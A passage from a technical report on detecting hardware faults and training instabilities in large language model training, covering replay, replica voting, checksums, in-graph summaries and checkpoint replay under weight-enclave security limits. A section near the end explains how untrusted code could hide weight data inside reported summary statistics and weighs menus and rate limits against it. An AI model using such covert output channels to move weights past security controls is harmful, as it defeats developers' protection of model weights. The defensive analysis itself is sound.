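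Lei and colleagues similarly found that the manufacturer's tests took hours and detected two of their eight faulty machines. An earlier ByteDance study had reported a detection rate of about 70%, but these eight machines had passed strict tests before joining the cluster, so machines with easily detected faults had been screened out.

The tests miss so many faults because many appear only with a particular operation, number format or range of values. One GPU in Zheng and colleagues' study multiplied fp32 matrices incorrectly only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. Four GPUs that failed at matrix multiplication all gave correct answers in bf16 and fp16 but wrong ones in at least one other format.

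Many faults are also intermittent. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and the loss went wrong in only one run. Another GPU passed every test after a reboot but failed again a month later. Across Zheng and colleagues' GPUs, the share of replays that produced an error ranged from 100% to one in 100 million.

A fixed test can't cover all these conditions. The training job itself is a better test, since it uses the operations and data that triggered the fault.

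### Repeating a suspicious step

Google used to need many hours to find a machine with silent data corruption (SDC), and then had to repeat many possibly corrupted steps. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a faster method. When a step's metrics look suspicious, the system immediately runs that step again and compares each chip's checksums of intermediate results between the two runs. Training is deterministic, so a healthy chip given the same inputs should produce the same checksums both times. A wrong value soon spreads to other chips, so the earliest mismatch presumably identifies the faulty chip.

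Google replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays revealed real hardware corruption. In a run of 100,000 steps, that would mean 250 replays, 15 of which would reveal corruption. The false alarms matter little because each adds only about one step to the run. Google now usually identifies a faulty chip within a few minutes of its first intermittent errors.

The method never checks a step whose metrics look normal, and most of ByteDance's incidents were silent. It would also miss a chip that makes exactly the same mistake twice, unless the system compares that chip with another one.

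ByteDance's SDCHunter, which Zheng and colleagues built, compares different machines. After an alert, it splits the job's data-parallel replicas into two halves and gives both the same batches. It hashes only the tensors that accelerators send one another, as does the lighter version of OpGuard, which found 21 faulty machines. If the halves disagree and there is no majority, SDCHunter adds another replica on spare healthy machines to determine which is wrong.

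SDCHunter finds a suspect group of machines in fewer than 100 training steps and slows those steps by less than 4%. The job can then drop the suspect machines and resume within an hour. SDCHunter next compares the suspect group layer by layer with a healthy one to find the faulty GPU, which takes up to another hour but doesn't hold up training.

As with OpGuard, the comparison works only if both runs are deterministic, so ByteDance keeps the choice of kernels and the order of additions fixed throughout production training. This changed the step time by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

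### A vote among replicas

Wang's SCOUT checks for faults regularly instead of waiting for an alert. It compares accelerators that hold the same part of the model in different data-parallel replicas. Their results normally differ because they process different text, so SCOUT gives them identical work:

1. Between training steps, one accelerator sends its saved input for a layer, and the state of its random-number generator, to the others.
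2. Each accelerator runs the layer on that input.
3. Each reduces its result to a 64-bit signature, which is a fingerprint that also depends on the order of the values.
4. The accelerators exchange signatures, and SCOUT looks for one that more than half of them share.

Suppose four replicas return these signatures, shortened here to four characters:

| Replica | Signature |
|---|---|
| A | 9f3a |
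| B | 9f3a |
| C | 27c1 |
| D | 9f3a |

Three of the four replicas agree, which is more than half, so SCOUT reports replica C as faulty. If D had also returned 27c1, the vote would be two against two, and SCOUT would report a disagreement without identifying which replicas are faulty. With only two replicas, a disagreement can never produce a majority, so the operator would have to remove both. The accelerator that supplies the input can be faulty too, because the vote only requires all replicas to start from the same values.

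The vote fails if most of the replicas compute the same wrong answer, and it misses a fault that doesn't recur during a check. To trigger more faults, SCOUT can repeat the test with the inputs multiplied by 0.1 and by 10. Testing one layer of a 50-layer model with three versions of the input every 20 steps adds about $3/(20 \times 50) = 0.3\%$ to the computation.

SCOUT located all 344 numerical errors in its main test and raised no false alarms in 30 fault-free runs. But Wang injected these errors in software, on at most 16 GPUs, so the results don't show how many real defects SCOUT would catch.

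SCOUT also uses the votes to judge which checkpoints are reliable. After confirmed corruption, it restores the most recent checkpoint that its checks support, even if newer ones exist. This is safer than restoring the newest, but a clean test of one layer can't prove that every weight is correct.

A similar comparison can find an accelerator that has stopped. A separate process on each host's CPU reads a record of the accelerator's current step, its current operation and the exchange it is about to join. If the job hangs, the processes compare these records, without needing any tensor values. A record that is behind the others, or describes a different exchange, shows engineers which accelerator to investigate.

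### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Matrix multiplication takes up most of the time in training, so repeating every one would be expensive. An older technique checks the answer with a much smaller calculation. If $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, then

$$(AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1}).$$

The left side adds up each row of the finished product. The right side adds up the rows of $B$ first and then multiplies $A$ by the resulting column, which is far cheaper than multiplying two matrices. For example,

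$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of the product add up to 41 and 93. The rows of $B$ add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying $A$ by the column of these two sums also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty chip returned 54 instead of 50, the second row of the product would add up to 97 instead of 93, which would reveal the error.

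In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) took 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy machine running the same program. The checksums they tested did not reliably detect silent data corruption, and they concluded that recomputation might be the best option. They suggested adding a spare replica that repeats the work of a different replica at each step and compares the gradients.

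Altenbernd and colleagues suspect that the checksums failed because the faults were outside the matrix units, where these checksums can't detect them. Zheng and colleagues' ByteDance data make this plausible, since ordinary matrix multiplication was the first operation to go wrong on only about 17% of the faulty GPUs.

The other explanation is rounding. The two sides of the equation are never exactly equal in bf16, and the normal difference can be larger than the error caused by a fault. GPUs add up the products inside a bf16 multiplication in fp32 and round only the final result. Lei and colleagues reduced the noise by having AEGIS compute its checksum from the fp32 values before that rounding. In tests with injected errors, checksums computed after rounding needed errors about 10,000 times larger for a similar detection rate, and in production they didn't locate any faults.

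AEGIS applies a similar check to attention. In the backward pass, the gradient for the value vectors is $dV = P^{T}dO$, where $P$ holds the attention weights and $dO$ is the gradient arriving from the next operation. Each row of $P$ comes from a softmax and adds up to 1, so

$$\mathbf{1}^{T}dV = (P\mathbf{1})^{T}dO = \mathbf{1}^{T}dO .$$

The columns of $dV$ and $dO$ must therefore have the same sums. This also catches many errors in computing $P$ itself.

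When a checksum looks wrong, AEGIS recomputes the suspicious part while the GPU would otherwise be idle. It reports a fault only if the two results differ.

AEGIS detected 12 of its 18 incidents by checking computation that the job was already repeating. When a run recomputes activations for the backward pass, AEGIS compares their XOR fingerprints with those from the forward pass. Checksums and related warnings accounted for the other six. These counts don't show which method is better, because AEGIS applied the checksums to only a sample of operations, which helped keep the total slowdown to 0.86%.

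One of the eight test machines had a memory fault that flipped a single bit between the two passes. The memory's error correction didn't report it, but the fingerprints differed. AEGIS detected all eight machines, though no single check caught every one. Other tests during the deployment found one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that AEGIS didn't cover.

### Watching the gradient and the optimizer

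Altenbernd and colleagues use statistics that are cheap enough to compute at every step. They calculate the typical size of the optimizer's update for each group of weights and take the largest, $R_t$. If $U_{t,p}$ is the update to weight $p$ at step $t$, then

$$R_t = \max_{P} \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} U_{t,p}^2},$$

where $P$ is a group of weights. They flag the step if

$$|R_t - R_{t-1}| > \frac{\mu}{\alpha\sqrt{\Delta G_t}} .$$

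Here $\mu$ is the average change in $R_t$ during the warm-up phase, $\Delta G_t$ is the increase in the gradient norm since the previous step, and $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity. With the chosen value of $\alpha = 0.05$, a rise of 4 in the gradient norm sets the threshold at $10\mu$, and a rise of 100 lowers it to $2\mu$. A smaller change in the update is therefore enough to raise suspicion when the gradient norm has also jumped.

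Engineers also flag any gradient norm that is infinite or NaN. An infinite norm can otherwise go unnoticed, because clipping divides its threshold by infinity and scales the whole gradient to zero. The optimizer then updates the weights using only its running averages, and every accelerator's work in that step is lost.

The program recomputes a flagged step from the same weights and data. If the jump disappears, the original result was probably corrupt. If it returns, the cause is more likely to be the training text or the model. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which raised the final loss by 0.08 to 0.12. Recomputation brought the loss back to normal, and detection slowed training by about 1%. The test conditions were favorable because the researchers chose faults with large effects and turned them off during recomputation.

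Simple monitoring works less well on real defects. Zheng and colleagues compared several methods, though not this exact one:

| What the method monitors | Real faulty GPUs detected | Injected faults detected | Average delay, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 25%, together with gradient norm | 16% | 127 |
| Gradient norm | 25%, together with loss | 17% | 109 |
| Optimizer's running averages and similar statistics | 50% | 33% | 25 |
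| Hashes, with SDCHunter | 100% | 91% | 3 |

SDCHunter's 91% on injected faults is a fairer figure than its 100% on real faulty GPUs, because those GPUs appear to be the 40 that it had already found in production.

None of the statistical methods in the comparison could identify which GPU was at fault. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that each accelerator could compute their statistic before the AllReduce, which would identify the source, but they tested only one GPU.

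### Faults that barely change the loss

When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch on faulty machines, the loss curves looked the same as on healthy ones, but the weights steadily drifted away from those trained on healthy machines. This drift isn't necessarily harmful. Models fine-tuned on most of the faulty machines did about as well as normal ones, and their answers differed no more than if the data had been shuffled differently. But on one machine the loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning, and the finished model got every test question wrong.

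*TrainSDC* tests which errors do lasting damage by corrupting values in different parts of two small models, with about 124 and 135 million parameters. Errors in the value vectors or the feed-forward layers caused large jumps in the loss that soon faded. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how much attention each token pays to the others, hardly changed the loss at first but left it furthest from normal at the end. The softmax and later operations shrink the visible disturbance, but the model has still attended to the wrong tokens and learned from the result.

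A loss monitor is therefore least likely to catch some of the most harmful errors. TrainSDC instead computes the queries and keys twice and compares fingerprints of the two results. For the rest of the forward pass, it measures how much the signal grows from one point to the next and compares that growth across accelerators.

To protect the backward pass, TrainSDC multiplies the loss by $2^{15}$ beforehand and divides the gradients by the same amount afterwards, which leaves the correct update unchanged. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 makes a number larger, sometimes enormously so, while flipping it from 1 to 0 makes it smaller. Small gradients have more zeros in the important exponent bits, so scaling them up makes a flipped bit more likely to shrink a gradient than to blow it up.

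Corrupting ten values at a time in a billion-parameter model raised its final loss by 0.017. A loss-spike detector made no difference, but TrainSDC removed almost all of the increase, mostly by scaling the loss. Checking only the queries and keys hardly helped, because the test also injected errors elsewhere. The full method slowed the two test models by 1.65% and 6.76%. It assumes that faults are brief and don't repeat, so the query and key check could miss a defect that produces the same wrong result twice.

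### Do these methods need tensors on the host?

None of them has to send whole tensors to the host. The table is partly inferred from how the methods work.

| Method | What the host needs to receive |
|---|---|
| Google's replay | Step metrics and checksums |
| SDCHunter | Hashes |
| SCOUT's vote | Up to 4 KB per tensor, which the CPU turns into an 8-byte signature |
| SCOUT's hang detection | Progress records |
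| AEGIS | The result of each check |
| Altenbernd and colleagues' detector | A few statistics per step |
| TrainSDC | Fingerprints or a yes or no, and a few ratios |

Some existing software would still conflict with a ban on callbacks. Google's central controller runs Python operations on the TPU hosts to monitor metrics and trace silent data corruption (SDC). SCOUT installs PyTorch hooks and finishes computing its signatures on the CPU. A developer could probably move the signature calculation onto the accelerator and compile the checks into the training program, but would have to rewrite these tools.

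Hardware faults, like the timing bugs described earlier, can become harder to find when engineers monitor them. When Zheng and colleagues added heavy monitoring to two defective GPUs, the GPUs' error rates fell and NaNs appeared that hadn't been there before. Ma and colleagues had a machine that produced wrong gradients at every step when they compared results once per step, but very few errors when they compared every part of each layer. They think the extra waiting reduced the load on the chip.

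Engineers need the actual output values to work out what is physically wrong with a chip. Lei and colleagues plotted the wrong numbers in one 768-by-2,048 output and saw a regular pattern. They traced it to a single execution unit on the GPU, which failed only when it used its matrix hardware. But a training team can replace the GPU without knowing which part failed.

Realistic test data may be the harder requirement for a weight enclave to meet. Some defects appear only with the model, checkpoint and text that first triggered them, so a test with random weights outside the enclave could miss them. Engineers would have to keep suspect accelerators inside the enclave, with access to the real weights, while they confirmed the fault.

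## What can summaries computed inside the graph replace?

Most of the diagnoses so far needed only a few numbers per step. A compiled program can return them without a callback, as long as engineers decide what to measure before compiling.

### How a summary leaves the graph

The accelerator reduces a tensor to a small statistic, such as a norm or a maximum, and returns it as an ordinary output next to the loss. This simplified JAX example does so for every layer of a model:

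```python
def loss_fn(weights, batch):
    def run_layer(x, layer_weights):
        x = layer(x, layer_weights)
        stats = jnp.stack([rms(x), jnp.max(jnp.abs(x))])
        return x, stats

    x = embed(weights, batch)
    x, stats = jax.lax.scan(run_layer, x, weights["layers"])
    return loss_from(x, batch), stats

(loss, stats), grads = jax.value_and_grad(
    loss_fn, has_aux=True)(weights, batch)
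```

`jax.lax.scan` loops over the layers. It passes `x` from each layer to the next and, according to JAX's documentation, stacks the second output of every pass into one array. For a model with 100 layers, `stats` has 100 rows and two columns and takes up 800 bytes in fp32. With `has_aux=True`, JAX differentiates only the loss and returns everything else unchanged. Keras' *Writing a training loop from scratch in JAX* uses the same option to return updated variables along with the loss.

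Computing summaries inside the graph and returning them as outputs avoids several problems with callbacks. The compiler can't drop a value that the program returns. Each statistic appears once per step, even if the backward pass recomputes the layer. The host can read the statistics when it reads the loss, so reading them doesn't add another wait.

Gradient statistics are just as easy to return, because the training step already computes the gradient of every weight. To get the gradient at a layer's output, an engineer can add a tensor of zeros to that output and differentiate with respect to the zeros.

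Passing statistics up through every function by hand is tedious in a large codebase. *AXLearn* (Lee, Gunter and colleagues, 2025) describes how Apple's training system automates this. Each module saves its summaries in its own store, and when the module finishes, the system moves them into the store of the module that called it. With Google's learned_optimization library, an engineer tags a value by name, and a transformation then finds the tagged values and returns them in a dictionary (*Summary tutorial*).

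### Five useful summaries

For a tensor with elements $x_1, \dots, x_n$, or a weight matrix $W$ that the optimizer changes by $\Delta W$, these five cover much of what engineers look for:

| Summary | Formula | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square (RMS) | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^2}$ | Typical size of the elements |
| Maximum | $\max_i \lvert x_i\rvert$ | A single extreme value |
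| Non-finite count | number of $x_i$ that are NaN or infinite | The first layer with a NaN or overflow |
| Histogram | $h_k$ = number of $x_i$ with $2^k \le \lvert x_i\rvert < 2^{k+1}$ | Values drifting towards the limits of the format |
| Update-to-weight ratio | $\lVert \Delta W\rVert / \lVert W\rVert$ | Steps that are too large, or too small to survive rounding |

The RMS and the maximum complement each other. If one element in a million is 1,000 and the rest are 1, the RMS is only 1.4, but the maximum is 1,000. A NaN turns both into NaN, so engineers need the count to see how many elements went wrong.

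How to interpret the update-to-weight ratio depends on the number format of the weights. A ratio of 0.001 may be harmless if the program stores the weights in fp32, but in bf16 many of the updates would be lost to rounding, as in the earlier example of adding 0.001 to 1.

When several accelerators each hold part of a tensor, they should compute its RMS by adding up the squares and the counts across all parts, then dividing and taking the square root. For example, if two equally sized parts have RMS values of 1 and 7, the RMS of the whole is $\sqrt{(1+49)/2} = 5$, whereas averaging the two values would give 4. Kauldron, a training library for JAX, supports this by computing a metric's state inside the compiled function and aggregating it later.

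Averaging over layers can also hide problems in individual layers. During a pilot run described in *No Second Run* (2026), the overall measure of expert load balance looked normal while layers 15 and 18 were badly unbalanced.

### Keeping the last steps on the accelerator

Some training programs record statistics only occasionally. The dashboard in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), for example, logs the loss, gradient norm and NaN counts every 500 steps. A program that records only the current value at every 500th step has less than a 1% chance of catching a spike that lasts four steps. Half the spikes in the first phase of the *K2-Horizon* run lasted four steps or fewer.

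One remedy is to keep a running maximum on the accelerator and return it at the end of each interval. The documentation for Haliax, another JAX library, shows how to carry such running statistics through a loop. The maximum captures the spike but not the steps that led up to it.

For those, the program can keep a ring buffer in accelerator memory. It passes this array, which has room for, say, 100 steps, from one training step to the next. At step $t$, the accelerator writes its summaries to row $t \bmod 100$, overwriting the row from 100 steps earlier. The host receives nothing from the buffer until an alarm goes off, for instance because the gradient norm passes a limit or the non-finite count rises above zero. A second program, compiled in advance, then returns the whole array.

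A buffer could preserve some of the information that the AllReduce normally hides. If each of 16,384 accelerators computed the norm of its own gradient before the exchange, returning all the norms would take 66 kB per step, or 29.5 GB over the 450,000 steps of the K2-Horizon run. If the accelerators instead kept the last 100 steps of norms in the buffer and released them only after an alarm, each release would be 6.6 MB. One release for each of the 376 spike episodes the team counted, including those on discarded branches, would total 2.5 GB.

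The accelerator should evaluate the alarm itself and stop overwriting the buffer when the alarm goes off. K2-Horizon's external monitor checked the loss every 30 minutes, which is 90 steps if a step takes 20 seconds. By the time such a monitor reacted, most of a 100-step buffer could hold data from steps after the spike. The job also has to read the buffer before restarting, because loading a checkpoint would normally erase the buffer.

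A short buffer works for sudden faults, but some faults build up over thousands of steps. Two studies have looked for statistics that reveal these slower faults earlier.

### Watching the state that a fault changes first

The gradient norm is an alarm that almost anything can set off. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* proposes starting from a particular fault instead. Engineers work out where the fault first leaves a lasting effect and what pattern it should produce there, then measure that pattern in the affected values in the form the model uses.

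The main example is rounding error in the backward pass of FlashAttention. If the errors are biased, they push the attention weights in the same few directions at every step. Over $n$ steps, the biased part grows in proportion to $n$, while random errors grow only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. The fault should therefore show up as a change in the weights concentrated in a few directions.

The researchers compare the weights with those from 500 steps earlier, which removes everything the weights already contained. They then compute the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the difference, which measure its strength in each of a set of perpendicular directions, and combine them into an effective number of directions:

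$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2} .$$

Four equal singular values give $D = 4$. Singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.2, because nearly all the change is in one direction.

They tested this on a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, which uses about 1 billion of them for each token. To imitate rounding errors, they removed fraction bits from two tensors in the backward pass of attention. In the harshest run, which kept none of the stored fraction bits, the loss began rising near step 19,000. At step 15,000 the loss and gradient norm were still falling, but $D$ for the recent change in the attention weights was 87% of its value in a healthy run, compared with 97% for the weights themselves. The size of the change was 104% of its healthy value, so an ordinary update norm would not have revealed the fault.

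Milder faults were easier to see in the product of the query weights $W_q$ and key weights $W_k$ than in the separate weights. Attention uses the two only through their product, so the researchers also measured how the changes in both affect $W_q W_k^{T}$. In a run that kept one fraction bit, the loss began to rise at step 36,000. At step 35,000, $D$ was 17% below normal for the separate weights and 26% below for the product. With two fraction bits, $D$ was 3.5% below normal for the separate weights and 9.9% below for the product.

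The study's second monitor measures how sharply the router in each mixture-of-experts layer chooses between experts. If the router gives expert $i$ a probability $p_i$ for some token, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

With 128 experts, $H$ ranges from 0, when the router puts all its probability on one expert, to 4.85, when it gives every expert equal probability. The usual count of tokens per expert can fail to show a collapse. If the router sends half the tokens to one expert and half to another, each with certainty, the two experts receive equal numbers of tokens even though $H$ is 0.

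The two monitors could help engineers tell faults apart. At step 15,000 of the harshest attention run, the router entropy was within 0.6% of normal, while $D$ for the attention product was about 13% low. Turning off the penalty that balances the experts changed the router entropy by about 16% and $D$ by less than 2%.

Both monitors could run inside the graph. For the largest matrices tested, a shortcut reduced the time to compute the singular values from 3.6 seconds to 0.12 seconds on one Huawei accelerator. The attention monitor also needs the weights from 500 steps earlier, so the accelerators would have to store an older copy of some weights alongside the current ones.

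Healthy updates can be concentrated too, so $D$ is informative only when compared with a healthy run of the same model, which a developer training its largest model doesn't have. The researchers also knew which fault they had injected. Their results show that a well-chosen statistic can give thousands of steps of warning, but not that engineers would have chosen it for a fault they hadn't seen before.

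### Spectral alignment

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training*, look for a warning sign that doesn't need a healthy twin. Every weight matrix has one input direction that it amplifies most, called its principal singular vector, $u_1$. For each input $h_i$ to a layer, they compute the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\text{SA}_i = \frac{h_i \cdot u_1}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert u_1\rVert} .$$

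In a healthy layer, some inputs give positive values and others negative, so the average is close to zero. If nearly all the values have the same sign, the layer pushes every input in the same direction. Qiu and colleagues argue that training then strengthens $u_1$ further, which makes the layer's outputs and gradients grow until the loss explodes. They derive this for a simplified network without attention or normalization layers, assuming the inputs already point almost exactly along $u_1$.

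They tested the measure on two small models, each with one stable run and one that failed:

| | GPT-2 with low-precision FlashAttention | Qwen2.5-0.5B with a high learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss exploded | Around step 11,000 | Around step 647 |
| Average alignment reached about −0.2 | By step 6,671 | By step 76 |
| Average alignment in the stable run | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |

More familiar statistics were harder to interpret. The weight matrix's largest singular value was 7.5 in a stable GPT-2 run, but a value of about 2.5 preceded the failure in the Qwen model. A maximum activation of 20 was normal in one model and a sign of failure in the other. In the failing GPT-2 run, the gradient's largest singular value even fell from 0.08 to 0.01.

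Spectral alignment would suit an in-graph summary well. The accelerator can estimate $u_1$ by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the weight matrix, and it needs to return only one number per layer, the share of positive values. Qiu and colleagues used PyTorch hooks to record the Qwen model's inputs and weights, but the calculation doesn't require them.

The evidence is still limited. In both experiments, the researchers first found the unstable layer by other means and then measured alignment there. An engineer monitoring 100 layers wouldn't know which one to watch, and two stable runs are too few to estimate how often a healthy layer would raise a false alarm.

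Training a monitor is another way to avoid fixed thresholds. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) trains a small recurrent model on gradient, loss and optimizer statistics from undisturbed runs, and treats later departures from the learned pattern as warnings. This also requires healthy runs to learn from.

### How much data do summaries release?

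A thousand fp32 numbers take up 4 kB. If a program returned that much at every step of the K2-Horizon run, the total would be

$$4\ \text{kB} \times 450{,}000 = 1.8\ \text{GB} .$$

The model's 375 billion weights take up 750 GB in bf16, so the summaries would total 0.24% of that size, far below the 5% a year that RAND suggests as an output limit for SL4. Steps the run repeated after rollbacks would add somewhat to the total.

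A larger set of summaries gets closer to the limit. Reporting one norm per expert in StepFun's model takes 48 kB per step, which would come to 21.6 GB over the same run, or 2.9% of the size of the weights. Engineers could reduce this by reporting less often or by rounding each number to 8 bits, which is precise enough for most plots.

These figures describe the data that accelerators send to their hosts, much of which would never have to leave the enclave. In the SL5 design, the accelerator encrypts its results, so it could send the summaries with the loss to whichever trusted machine is allowed to decrypt it.

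### Why a small output can still be unsafe

If untrusted code decides what goes into the summaries, four kilobytes of them can hold any four kilobytes of data. A number labeled as a norm could be part of something else, and nobody could tell by looking at it. Returning values as ordinary outputs doesn't limit their size either. For example, Cerebras, which makes AI accelerators, offers a function that marks a tensor as an output of the graph, and the program fetches the tensor's value whenever it logs the loss.

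A developer can address much of this concern by limiting researchers to a fixed list of summaries. Reviewers approve a few functions, such as the five in the table above, along with the tensors they apply to, the number format and the reporting interval. Researchers may choose from the list but can't add to it without another review. The review has to cover the choice of tensors as well as the functions, because the maximum of a one-element tensor is that element. Setting a minimum size for any group of values that a summary covers would also help.

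A menu of summaries can't remove the risk entirely, because code elsewhere in the program still influences the values being summarized. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for AI agents, treats the choice between several legitimate outputs as a possible channel for hidden information, and recommends fixed templates and rate limits to keep that channel small. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) considers it probably futile to try to stop every bit from leaking out of an AI cluster.

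So the developer also needs a rate limit that the training program can't change. With a limit of 4 kB per step, a program that misused every summary could release at most 0.24% of the K2-Horizon weights over the whole run. The limit also has to cover on-device buffers, because otherwise someone who could trigger the alarm repeatedly could release the buffer at every step.

### What summaries can't show

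Engineers can use a summary to answer only the questions they anticipated before the failure. Suppose the loss spikes and an engineer suspects the program code in the batch. If the training program returned only the average loss over all the text, the engineer has no separate loss for the code.

Summaries also discard the individual values. In the earlier example of "Command" and "ery", the largest token loss would have been 610, but that number alone doesn't show which token caused it. A menu could include the position of the largest value, so that engineers could look up the text. That works for one or a few tokens, but it wouldn't reveal a pattern such as damage to whole rows of a tensor, because rearranging the elements leaves the RMS, the maximum and the histogram unchanged. A fingerprint is more reliable than any of these statistics for detecting a flipped bit.

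Adding a summary requires recompiling the program. In an example from PyTorch's documentation for XLA, compilation took almost three minutes in total for a small 50-layer model on one TPU chip. Lee and colleagues avoid this delay after a crash by reusing the compiled program, but the compiled program can't be reused when a new output changes it. The testing and signing that Thiergart and colleagues require would make the delay much longer in a weight enclave.

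Recompiling can also make the fault disappear, as adding a print can, and the engineer then still has no measurement of it.

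## What can be learned offline from checkpoints and replay?

Training runs already save checkpoints, which engineers can use to investigate a fault afterward. A checkpoint contains the weights and the optimizer's running averages at one step. Replaying training from the checkpoint also recovers the activations and gradients, which the accelerators have since overwritten, but only if the replay matches the original run closely enough.

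### Reading a fault from the weights

An engineer with a checkpoint can compute any statistic of the weights, even one nobody thought of before the failure. Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* for MIST, a family of models that learn from molecules written as text. When they trained MIST on more data, the loss sometimes jumped and never recovered.

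For each weight matrix $W$, they computed the largest eigenvalue of $W^{T}W/N$, where $N$ is a normalizing constant. This eigenvalue measures how strongly $W$ amplifies the direction it amplifies most. Right after a spike, the largest eigenvalues of the feed-forward matrices suddenly became much more alike, while those of the attention matrices varied about as much as before. The typical size of the eigenvalues hardly changed, as if values of 1, 2 and 3 had all become 2.

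This pointed to the feed-forward layers but didn't establish a cause, because the change appeared after the spike and could have resulted from it. Wadell and colleagues tested other explanations with new training runs. The spikes also occurred in fp32, on three types of GPU and with the data in a different order. A much lower learning rate prevented them but led to a worse final loss. The team stabilized training by normalizing the inputs to each layer and by giving old steps less weight in the optimizer's average of squared gradients.

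Engineers can also use checkpoints to find out whether a spike did lasting damage. The training loss of BioMatrix, a model of biological sequences and text, had several brief spikes. *BioMatrix* (2026) compares held-out loss at checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and finds that it is essentially the same. This test requires forward passes but not the original batches.

Some causes leave only an indirect trace in the weights. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox et al., 2026) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter model that Gensyn trained so that outsiders could verify every step. In an earlier attempt, the gradient norm began creeping up after about 25,000 steps. The backward pass of attention, which used 8-bit integers, was returning a gradient of zero for the queries, and a learned scaling factor in QK-Norm kept growing to compensate. A series of checkpoints would show the factor growing,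 but an engineer would have to rerun the backward pass to see the zero gradient.

### What an exact replay needs

The weights alone are not enough to repeat a training step. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, built a system for checking whether an outside company fine-tuned a model as agreed. The checker restores a checkpoint, repeats selected steps and compares the results. Each checkpoint therefore has to contain:

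- the weights being trained
- the optimizer's running averages and step counters
- the position in the learning-rate schedule
- the state of the random-number generators
- the position in the training data

Leaving out any of these can change the rest of the run even if the restored weights look right. Engineers also need the batches themselves, the same compiled program and libraries, and normally the same type of accelerator. If the order of the data depends on the number of accelerators, they need the same number too. Donaghy and colleagues avoided this requirement by fixing a single order for the whole dataset before dividing it among the GPUs.

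The replay must also add numbers in the same order. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give an example in fp32:

$$(10^8 + 10^{-6}) - 10^8 = 0, \qquad (10^8 - 10^8) + 10^{-6} = 10^{-6} .$$

Neighboring fp32 numbers near $10^8$ are 8 apart, so the millionth survives only if the two large numbers cancel first.

In the backward pass of attention, several of a GPU's parallel processors contribute to the same gradient. In the usual fast version, each adds its part as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can change from run to run. The deterministic version of FlashAttention-3 fixes this order, which reduced the throughput of the backward pass by up to 37.9% in tests by Qiang and colleagues. Their improved schedule made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast, recovering part of the lost throughput. Making other operations deterministic usually slows them only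 a little, because they already add numbers in a fixed order or can easily be changed to do so.

A framework's deterministic mode may not be enough to make a replay exact. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), PyTorch's mode guarantees identical results only within one release on one platform, and raises an error if an operation has no deterministic version. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) describes a language model whose output matched bit for bit at only 30% of positions when the same process ran it twice. Deterministic mode didn't fix this, but disabling one library's attention kernel made every position match. This model was already trained, but a training run could have the same problem, so it makes sense to test a short replay before a long run begins.

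Some large training runs have supported exact replay. In 2022, Google could restart PaLM's training from any checkpoint and get the same results bit for bit. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes deterministic kernels for the whole training process and recommends them for finding the numerical causes of loss spikes. Gensyn's run stopped and restarted several times, and each time the team checked the repeated steps against hashes from before the stop.

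Some questions don't require identical bits. The repeated resumes in *K2-Horizon* cast suspicion on one checkpoint without them.

### Tracing a loss explosion to one rounding error

The most detailed diagnosis of this kind concerns a small GPT-2 model. For more than two years, users had reported that its loss exploded after several thousand steps when they trained it in bf16 with FlashAttention. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, recorded the batches from a failing run and reused them in every later experiment, changing one part of the calculation at a time. To save time, they watched spectral alignment, the warning sign described earlier, instead of always waiting for the loss to explode.

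The largest singular values of the weight matrices pointed to the second layer, and within it to a few attention heads. The experiments confirmed this and narrowed the search further:

| Change to the training program | Result |
|---|---|
| Process whole matrices instead of blocks | Still failed |
| Use FlashAttention only in layer 2 | Still failed |
| Use standard attention only in layer 2 | Stable |
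| Compute the attention output in fp32 | Stable |
| Compute it in fp32 for only six of the 12 heads | Stable |
| Compute only the product of the attention weights and values in fp32, before normalization | Stable |

To see why this product matters, let $O_T$ be the attention output at token $T$ and $dO_T$ the gradient arriving there. The backward pass uses their dot product, $\delta_T = dO_T \cdot O_T$. If rounding changes $\delta_T$ by $\varepsilon_T$, the resulting error in the gradient of the query weights has the form

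$$\alpha \sum_T \varepsilon_T\,(PK)_T^{T} X_T ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant, $X_T$ is the layer's input at token $T$, and $(PK)_T$ is the average of the keys weighted by attention.

Qiu and Yao found that the matrices $(PK)_T^{T} X_T$ looked similar across tokens and training steps, so the errors could cancel only if the $\varepsilon_T$ averaged about zero. But their sum stayed positive over the 100 steps examined before the failure, so the rounding errors kept pushing the weights in the same direction.

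The bias came from the softmax, which subtracts the largest score before exponentiating, so the largest exponential is $e^0 = 1$. If two tokens tie for the largest score, both get a weight of exactly 1, and the accelerator adds their values without rescaling them. In the affected features, most of these values were negative.

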